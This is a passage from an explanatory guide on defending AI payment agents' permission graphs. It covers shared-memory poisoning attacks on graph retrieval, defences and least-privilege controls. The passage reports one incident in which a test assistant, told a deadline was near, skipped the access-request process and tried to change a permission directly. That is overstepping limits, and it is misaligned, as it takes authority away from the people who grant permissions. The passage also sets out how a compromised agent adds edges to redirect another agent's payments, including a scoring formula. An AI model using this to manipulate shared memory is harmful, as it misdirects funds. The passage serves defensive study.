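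A forger may also target the list of who may speak for which team. If that list is in the same graph, the forger can authorise the help desk first and then add Dana. The company should keep the list where ordinary writers to the graph can't change it. Louck and colleagues treat the contents of the list as a governance question, and someone in the company has to decide who owns each team and update the record when managers leave.

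A standing check does not stop a person who has standing, such as the head of treasury, or an attacker who takes over that person's account, from writing false edges that pass every test. The rule above follows from the package study and the older languages, but no published experiment has applied a standing check to a permission graph.

### Authentic records and other people's edges

Even if every record an agent reads is authentic and comes from an authorised writer, someone else may have influenced which records the agent read. This matters most in memory-based access, where the agent searches a shared graph and receives only the few highest-scoring records.

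Suppose the payments agent searches its memory to find who approves payments on the operating account. One correct record names Omar, and another shows that Dana covered for him during his leave in March. If someone adds edges that rank the March record higher and push Omar's out of the search results, the agent may accept Dana's approval without reading any false statements.

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of attack in *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*. In their main example, an agent has to send money to the older of two authors. A compromised agent that uses the same memory adds six edges, which move an unrelated but trusted passage to the top of the results. The first agent then pays the wrong author. Checking the origin of each retrieved record doesn't reveal the attack, because the attacker wrote none of those records.

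In this shared-memory set-up, the attack misdirected 14 of the 132 transfers that the agent had previously made correctly. In a larger graph, it misdirected 22 of 499. The transfers took place in a simulated ledger, and the question was about dates of birth, so the test did not involve permissions.

The attack exploits how the memory ranks its records. HippoRAG2, one of the systems tested, uses personalised PageRank. The search divides a fixed total score among the entities named in the question, known as seeds, then spreads it along the edges. The agent receives the records with the highest scores. A new edge from a seed diverts some of the seed's score to the record at its other end.

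If an attacker adds an edge of weight W from each seed to a chosen record, that record gains approximately:

```
gain  =  (1 − α) × sum over seeds of   score(seed) × W
                                     ────────────────────
                                     W + strength(seed)
```

The strength of a seed is the total weight of its existing edges, and α is the share of the score that returns to the seeds at each step (0.5 in HippoRAG2). The attacker's record enters the results when this gain exceeds the gap between its original score and the score of the last record selected. Fei and colleagues call this the flip condition.

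They give an example with five seeds. Four have a score of about 0.001 and a strength of 3, and the fifth has a score of 0.012 and a strength of 20. The attacker adds one edge of weight 1 from each:

```
gain  =  0.5 × (4 × 0.001/4  +  0.012/21)  ≈  0.00079
gap   =                                       0.00076
```

The gain is slightly larger than the gap, so the condition predicts a change. When the researchers added the edges, the wrong record entered the top five in fifth place, while the correct record stayed first. A changed selection therefore doesn't always produce a wrong answer.

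An administrator can calculate the flip condition before any attack. The researchers recorded their predictions for a new graph before attacking it. Given one query that flipped and one that did not, the predictions ranked the flipped query higher about 99 percent of the time. This is strong evidence that they have identified the mechanism, at least for this type of search.

The attacker doesn't need direct access to the edges. In another test, the attacker could only add short passages of text, which HippoRAG2 automatically turned into edges. On 36.5 percent of 200 queries, this changed the selection even though none of the attacker's passages appeared in it. The effect on answers was smaller, with 8 of 140 correct answers becoming wrong.

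### Filtering before and after the search

A natural defence is to identify edges from untrusted writers and discard any selected record close to those edges. Fei and colleagues compared this filter with several alternatives on long conversations between two people, treating one speaker as the attacker and the other as the victim. The table shows how often each defence found the records needed to answer a question, first without an attack and then when the attacker added heavily weighted edges to one wrong record.

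| Defence | Needed records found, no attack | Questions with a correct record found, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 50.1% |
| Refuse everything the other speaker writes | 21.5% | 31.7% |
| Keep the other speaker's records but ignore all their edges | 33.1% | 47.8% |
| Discard selected records next to an untrusted edge | 21.0% | 54.2% |
| Discard selected records within two steps of one | 0.1% | 16.9% |
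| Own-records rule | 39.6% | 58.6% |

The two columns measure different things, so figures can only be compared within a column. Discarding records right next to an untrusted edge helped a little under this attack, but discarding records up to two steps away made the results far worse than having no defence.

The wider filter fails because the attacker chooses where the false edges attach, and connects one end to an entity from the question, such as the operating account. The correct record is usually attached to the same entity, so the filter discards it along with the wrong one. At the payments company, an attacker could get Omar's record discarded just by adding a suspicious edge to the account. The filter also runs too late to restore a record that the false edges have already pushed out of the results.

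The own-records rule filters edges before the memory runs a search for one party. It keeps another writer's edge only if the edge touches one of that writer's own records. The attacker's edges between the operating account and the March record would have no effect if the attacker wrote neither record. Everyone's records stay in the memory, and useful links to them still work. The rule requires the memory to record who wrote each edge. When software extracts an edge from a text, the text's author counts as the edge's writer.

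Fei and colleagues proved a limit on what an attacker can still do under this rule with personalised PageRank. If A is the set of the attacker's own records that the new edges touch, then:

```
total change in the scores    ≤   2/α × (score reaching A before
of everyone else's records               + score reaching A after)
```

With α at 0.5, the total change in scores is at most four times the score that reaches the attacker's own records, counted before and after the attack. An attacker with no relevant records can't change the scores of anyone else's records. An attacker who wants more influence needs records that receive more of the score, which makes those records more likely to appear in the results, where an ordinary origin check can find them.

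The rule prevented every misdirected transfer in the two experiments. In the two-person conversations, it did not measurably reduce performance in normal use, and under attack it did almost as well as a defence that was given the malicious edges in advance. When two parties had written different parts of a document collection, the rule reduced the share of needed records found by up to 3.2 percentage points. It added about 0.05 seconds to a search.

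The rule still lets an attacker displace a correct record by attaching thousands of their own records to the entities in a question. Those records can absorb the score that would have reached the right answer. In the conversation memory, this could remove the correct record for at most 9.7 percent of questions, and the attacker can't choose what replaces it. For a payment, losing the correct record would more often lead to a refusal or a delay than to an approval, unless the missing record was a suspension.

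### Ranked searches and exact queries

These results apply to searches that rank records and return only the top results. Fei and colleagues examined ten ranking methods in widely used graph memories and found that an attacker could influence five of them without limit by adding edges or mentions. The other five ranked records mainly by their text, so extra edges had little or no effect.

The memory system Graphiti can rank facts by how often people have mentioned them, and this ranking was especially easy to exploit. An attacker who resubmitted a few of the victim's own true facts pushed the fact that answered the question out of the top ten. The agent then got 70 percent of 66 questions wrong, all of which it had previously answered correctly. With the own-records rule, only one answer changed.

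The engine that checks Omar's permission doesn't rank the paths it finds, so adding other edges can't push his membership out of the results. To get Dana approved, an attacker has to create an edge on her path, where the engine can check the edge's signature and its writer's standing. The researchers did not test exact path queries, so this conclusion is based on how such queries work.

An exact query can become vulnerable in the same way if a tool truncates the result, because anyone who can influence its order can then influence who is on the list.

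Graphiti can also mark a stored fact as expired when someone contradicts it, without recording who caused the change. This could directly affect exact queries. In one experiment, a single contradicting message from the other speaker expired the victim's correct fact in 158 of 187 cases. An application that searched only for valid facts then got 64 percent of its previously correct answers wrong.

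A permission engine that ignores expired edges would have the same problem. If Omar tells a shared agent that his suspension is over, and the memory marks the suspension as expired, the engine will ignore it. Fei and colleagues avoided most of the damage by counting an expiry only if the victim or the fact's original writer had caused it, though one wrong answer remained. The engine should keep applying a suspension edge until someone entitled to lift the suspension has signed the change.

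## Limiting what the agent and the graph's writers can do

Some false edges may get into the graph despite provenance checks. A company can make such edges harder to add and limit how much money an agent will release because of one. Both measures apply least privilege, the principle that each person, program or agent should have only the permissions needed for the current task.

### Read-only accounts for agents

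The payments agent needs to read the permission graph but not change it. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues recommend connecting agents to a graph through a read-only database account. Neo4j already has read-only roles, so this may take a single change to the connection settings. The database then rejects any write, whichever model sends it and however persuasive the user was. The researchers did not test this defence, but the protection follows from how database accounts work.

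Even an easy fix may not be applied. When the researchers rechecked the production code graph after their experiments, it still met all five preconditions for the attack, including write access through a shared login.

Some graph tools have their own "read-only mode", which gives weaker protection. Neo4j's MCP server for Cypher queries had one, but a flaw (CVE-2026-35402) could let write operations through. The maintainers' advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-X3CV-R3G3-FPG9* (2026), reports that version 0.6.0 strengthened the checks. It adds that only limiting the permissions of the server's database credentials can guarantee what the server does.

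A read-only mode inside the tool has to detect every kind of query that can change data. If it misses one, the query can still run, because the tool's database account has permission to write. If the account itself is read-only, the database refuses the query even when the tool fails to detect it.

*CVE-2026-35402* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at only 2.3 out of 10. The score is based on the assumption that damage to the data would be limited, which may be fair for a typical database. But in a permission graph, one write can create 8,000 person-payment pairs, so the payments company should treat the flaw as serious.

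A read-only account for the agent doesn't stop imports or administrators from changing the graph, and it also blocks useful writes. For instance, the payments agent would have to record each approval in a separate log, so the graph would no longer hold that record to support Dana's next request.

### Separate rights for different edges

Some people and programs do have to write to the graph. An administrative model is a set of rules for who may add or remove which relationships, and computer scientists have published several for ReBAC. The take-grant rules are an early relative. For the payments company, a simple version might look like this:

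| Writer | May write |
|---|---|
| Personnel import | Memberships of individuals in ordinary teams, but not treasury |
| Head of treasury | Memberships of other people in treasury |
| Account owner | Which teams may approve payments on the account |
| Security team | Suspensions and their removal |
| Payments agent | Nothing |

Under these rules, a false personnel record cannot put Dana in treasury, because the import does not have permission to write that edge. However, the head of treasury must enter every new member by hand.

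A database account with the right to create membership edges may be able to create them for any team. The company would therefore probably need a small write service in front of the database to check each change against the table. Only this service would have the password for writing. This would make it an obvious target, but one service is easier to protect than every program that used to share the password.

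Ownership edges need more care than their immediate effect suggests. If someone makes Dana the owner of treasury, she gains no right to approve payments, so the formula for an edge's reach gives zero new person-payment pairs. But she can now choose treasury's members, and could add an accomplice who would then be able to approve payments.

### A second approver for edges with wide reach

Changes to source code usually need a colleague's review, as Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues point out, but changes to a graph often need only write access. The write service could require a second approver for the changes that matter most. Before saving an edge, it would calculate how many new person-payment pairs the edge creates.

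If the company sets the threshold at 1,000 pairs, the service would hold the edge that nests support inside treasury (8,000 pairs) and the one that makes support an approver on the 70-payment account (2,800). Dana's individual membership creates only 200 pairs, so it would go through.

An attacker could get around this threshold by adding all 40 support staff to treasury one at a time. Each edge would create 200 pairs, for the same total of 8,000. To prevent this, the service could add up each writer's changes over a week, so that the sixth membership would trigger a review. The company could also require a second approver for every change to treasury. If that team of ten changes three times a year, this would add little work.

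The same calculation should cover deletions. Removing the suspension of the 12 contractors in treasury restores 2,400 pairs, although it adds no edge. Ownership edges should always need a second approver, because counting pairs doesn't measure their effect.

The second approver should see the effect of a change as well as the edge. For example, making support part of treasury sounds like a reorganisation. Showing that the change would let 40 more people approve 200 payments prompts the approver to ask whether those people should have that permission.

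Agents can still help with permission changes if they can propose them but not apply them. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker of KloudStax recommends this separation for agents that manage infrastructure, with an agent's change going through the same review as a person's before it is applied.

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* gives an example of what can happen otherwise. Developers were testing an assistant that could file requests for access. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Although nobody had attacked the assistant or told it to do so, within seconds it skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly.

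### Checks at every tool call

If a false edge gets in despite these controls and nests support inside treasury, the damage depends on what the agent can do. In the session hosted by Neo4j, Babeanu recommends checking every request when the agent makes it, instead of once at login. If Dana starts releasing 30 payments and an administrator deletes the false edge after the tenth, checking each request stops the other 20.

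A gateway can stop only the calls that pass through it, so the agent shouldn't hold its own password for the payment system. Thakker suggests a proxy that obtains a short-lived credential for each call and attaches it, so the agent never sees it. But he warns that a proxy which attaches credentials to any request is itself a confused deputy. At the payments company, the proxy should attach the credential only after the engine has allowed that particular payment. It should also identify each agent separately, so the payment log shows which agent released the money.

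In AuthZEN, the standard for messages between gateway and engine, a request's context can also name the agent and the task:

```
subject:   omar
action:    release, amount $4,000
resource:  payment 117
context:   payments agent, task 5521, 10:02
```

According to the OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026), its members approved the standard by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions. A final specification isn't revised further, so a company can build its gateways on this one and change engines later.

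The engine can attach extra information to its answer, such as an instruction to obtain a stronger login. Gazitt and colleagues allow a gateway that doesn't understand this information to reject a "true" answer, but they don't require it to. If the engine returned "true, provided that a second person confirms", an older gateway could ignore the condition and release the money. It is safer to return "false" until the confirmation has arrived. One of the standard's examples similarly combines a "false" answer with a request for a stronger login.

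The gateway, the messages and the engine can all work correctly and still release an unauthorised payment for Dana, because an enforcement point doesn't check whether the graph's data is true. Tighter limits on the agent can reduce the damage, but changing Dana's "allow" back to "deny" requires information from outside the graph.

### The user, the agent and the task

Thakker's rule for an agent that carries out a task for a person is that each request should carry both identities. The agent can then do only what both are allowed to do, and the logs show both names. Adding the permissions of the current task gives:

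```
allowed  =  user's permissions  ∩  agent's permissions
                                ∩  task's permissions
```

Suppose the 200 open payments consist of 150 payments of $4,000, 40 of $9,000 and 10 of $60,000, a total of $1.56 million. Omar may approve all of them, with no limit on the amount. The agent may release payments of up to $5,000, so it may release only the 150 payments of $4,000. If its current task is to release payment 117, it may release only that payment.

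In the true graph, Dana's set is empty, so the intersection is too. After someone nests support inside treasury, her set contains all 200 payments and the intersection contains only payment 117. Intersecting her set with the other two reduces the damage from 200 payments to one, but it doesn't reveal that Dana has no authority.

AuthZEN lets a gateway send the three checks in one message, but the gateway has to combine the answers correctly. Under the standard's "deny on first deny" option, the engine stops at the first refusal, which suits an intersection, where all three checks must pass. Under "permit on first permit", it stops at the first approval. If a developer chose that option by mistake, the gateway could release a payment because the agent was allowed to handle it, without checking the user's permission.

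### Permissions that last for one task

OpenFGA's *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents* shows how to set up the task's permissions. Agents start with none. When a task begins, the application writes tuples that let the task use particular tools or resources, and it deletes them when the task ends. A grant can expire after a fixed time or a fixed number of calls. The model can also require the calling agent to be the one assigned to the task, so another agent can't use the same grant.

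For payment 117, the rule could be:

```
task may release payment  if
    a grant names this task and this payment
    and the calling agent is assigned to this task
    and current time < grant time + 10 minutes
    and releases so far < 1
    and amount ≤ $5,000
```

A developer who starts from the guide's sample model would need to change it in two ways. The sample treats expiry and call limits as alternatives, so a payment grant with both needs a single condition that combines them. The sample also accepts grants with no condition, and the payments company should remove that option so that the engine rejects any grant without a time limit.

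OpenFGA doesn't track the number of calls. Whoever requests the check supplies the current count and time and names the calling agent. The gateway must therefore supply these values from its own records, because an agent that reported its own count could always report zero. The gateway also has to handle simultaneous requests, because two calls that arrive together, each with a count of zero, will both pass. The amount should come from the payment system, where a change to the graph can't affect it.

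The guide also warns that an application with separate rules for users and tasks has to check both. In its example of a project management system, either a user or a task can have permission to edit a project. If the application checks only the task's permission, an agent could edit a project on behalf of a user who has no access to it.

Sub-agents also start with no permissions. The main agent can share its task with a sub-agent, which then gets all the task's permissions, or the application can create a narrower task for it. Sharing is simpler, but a sub-agent that only compares an invoice with an order doesn't need the right to release money. Users can weaken the scheme by choosing "always allow this", an option the guide's model supports, which covers all of an agent's future tasks.

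Task grants create a new write path. At 40 payments a day, the application would write at least 80 tuples (one grant and one link between task and agent for each payment) and later delete them. If the agent wrote these tuples, it could grant itself anything, so a separate service has to write them. That service should be allowed to write task grants and no other edges.

Someone also has to decide which permissions a task needs. If Dana asks the agent to "clear my queue by noon", the matching permission might cover one payment or all 200. OpenFGA describes turning a user's intention into a set of permissions as an active area of research. Hingnikar and Aguiar write in *From Scopes To Intent* that inferring intent isn't a solved problem.

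For payments, a company can avoid most of this problem. In the design Biometric Update recommends, the assistant shows the user exactly what it will submit. When the user confirms, the system records the agent, the user's account, the resource and one permitted action. This permission works once and expires if unused. If the connection fails and the agent resends the request, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. The same design for payment 117 would prevent both a switch to another payment and an accidental double release.

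### What OWASP and NIST recommend

OWASP's (2025) list of the ten main risks for AI agents includes the misuse of legitimate tools and the abuse of identities and privileges. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the list's principle of "least agency" as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks.

Auth0 describes least agency as limiting how freely an agent can use its access without checking back with the user, which least privilege does not address. For example, two payments agents might both have permission to release $60,000, but only one might need a person's confirmation. A false edge is much more dangerous with the agent that can act alone.

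In the United States, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) began a project on the subject with a draft paper that drew more than 600 responses. Booth and three co-authors then published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. The system should keep a record of the agent's actions that the agent can't alter.

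NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and that stopping a confused deputy takes several measures together: delegation, least privilege, a separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to try, and deterministic access decisions. These measures help, but all four can work correctly and still allow an unauthorised action if the graph contains a false edge. Dana would delegate a narrow task to the agent, and a deterministic engine would approve it because of the false edge. Of the principles in the summary, human involvement seems the most likely to stop her, provided the person doesn't rely on the same graph.

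NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet all ten principles. In an earlier post, NIST cautioned that moving to modern authorisation systems doesn't automatically remove overly broad access. For example, a company could adopt AuthZEN and still let its agent release every payment.

### The damage from one false edge

The payments company can compare these limits by calculating how much money the nesting edge would let people release without authority. The table assumes that each person can start five payment tasks a day, except in the first row, where the agent has no limits. In the last row, someone from a list kept outside the graph must confirm any payment above $5,000, and the table assumes that they refuse every unauthorised payment.

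| What the agent can release | In one task | For Dana in a day | For all 40 support staff in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 payments at once | $1,560,000 | $1,560,000 | $1,560,000 |
| One payment per task, any amount | $60,000 | $300,000 | $1,560,000 |
| One payment per task, up to $5,000 | $4,000 | $20,000 | $600,000 |
| One payment per task, with outside confirmation above $5,000 | $4,000 | $20,000 | $600,000 |

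These are upper limits, and the company might lose less. Paying a genuine supplier a week early does little harm, but if someone has also changed the bank details, the company may lose the whole amount.

Limiting each task to one payment works well against Dana alone but poorly against the nesting edge, because 40 people can start 200 tasks between them. The value cap makes the larger difference in the last column because it protects the 50 payments above $5,000, which are worth $960,000 in total.

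The value cap and the outside confirmation prevent the same damage in the table. With the cap alone, the agent can't help with large payments, so staff must release them some other way. The agent can prepare every payment if outside confirmation is used instead, but the protection then depends on a person. If treasury staff wrongly confirmed 45 percent of the large payments, the rate at which Groschupp's participants allowed unjustified phone requests, the company could expect to release about $432,000 of the $960,000.

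The confirmation is useless if the system finds the confirmers by looking up treasury's members in the graph. Once the nesting edge is in the graph, all 40 support staff would qualify, so a colleague could confirm Dana's request. The agent must also not be able to confirm its own request. For riskier actions, Biometric Update recommends proof that an agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey or a biometric check. The person confirming should see the payee, the amount and any recent change to the bank details, and the confirmation should cover only that payment.

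A limit on the agent's total releases would help with the 150 small payments. If the agent can release at most $100,000 a day without confirmation, the $600,000 falls to $100,000. But this mostly delays unauthorised releases, which could still reach $500,000 if nobody notices the false edge for five working days.

### Delay, fatigue and lost usefulness

Each limit also affects legitimate payments. If the 200 payments represent a normal week, treasury handles 40 a day: 30 small ones, eight of $9,000 and two of $60,000. Confirming every payment would take 40 decisions a day, or about 10,000 in a year of 250 working days. Confirming only those above $5,000 would take ten a day. The $100,000 daily limit would let 25 of the 30 small payments through and send the other five to a person, bringing the total to 15 decisions a day.

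NIST's earlier post warns that people who receive constant approval requests may approve them by reflex, according to @IT's Japanese report *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. NIST compares this to people tiring of login prompts on their phones. A company that confirms all 40 payments a day might therefore catch fewer false ones than a company that confirms ten. NIST also warns that relying heavily on approvals can weaken accountability, since a record of someone's approval doesn't show that the person considered the request.

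Short-lived grants also cause delays. If Omar is at lunch when a confirmation request arrives, a ten-minute grant will expire before he sees the request. The company could start the ten minutes when he confirms, so that the grant stays short and he doesn't have to hurry. Requiring a second approver for changes to the graph causes similar delays. If the head of treasury is ill and a replacement needs access that day, someone must be able to act as deputy, and the company must keep the list of deputies outside the graph.

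Approving a set of actions in advance can reduce the number of interruptions. @IT reports that NIST gives the example of a "flight plan", which is set before an agent starts and defines what it may do. At the payments company, Omar could review a list of 40 payments each morning, with their payees, bank details and amounts, and store the approved list outside the graph. The agent could release only payments on that list, and the gateway would reject any whose details had changed since the review.

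With this design, Dana could use the false edge only to trigger a payment that Omar had already approved. The company would replace 40 interruptions with one longer review, though Omar might skim the list on a busy morning. An urgent invoice that arrived at noon would need its own confirmation. The agent would also be less useful because it could no longer decide for itself which payments to release, but that may be acceptable for payments.
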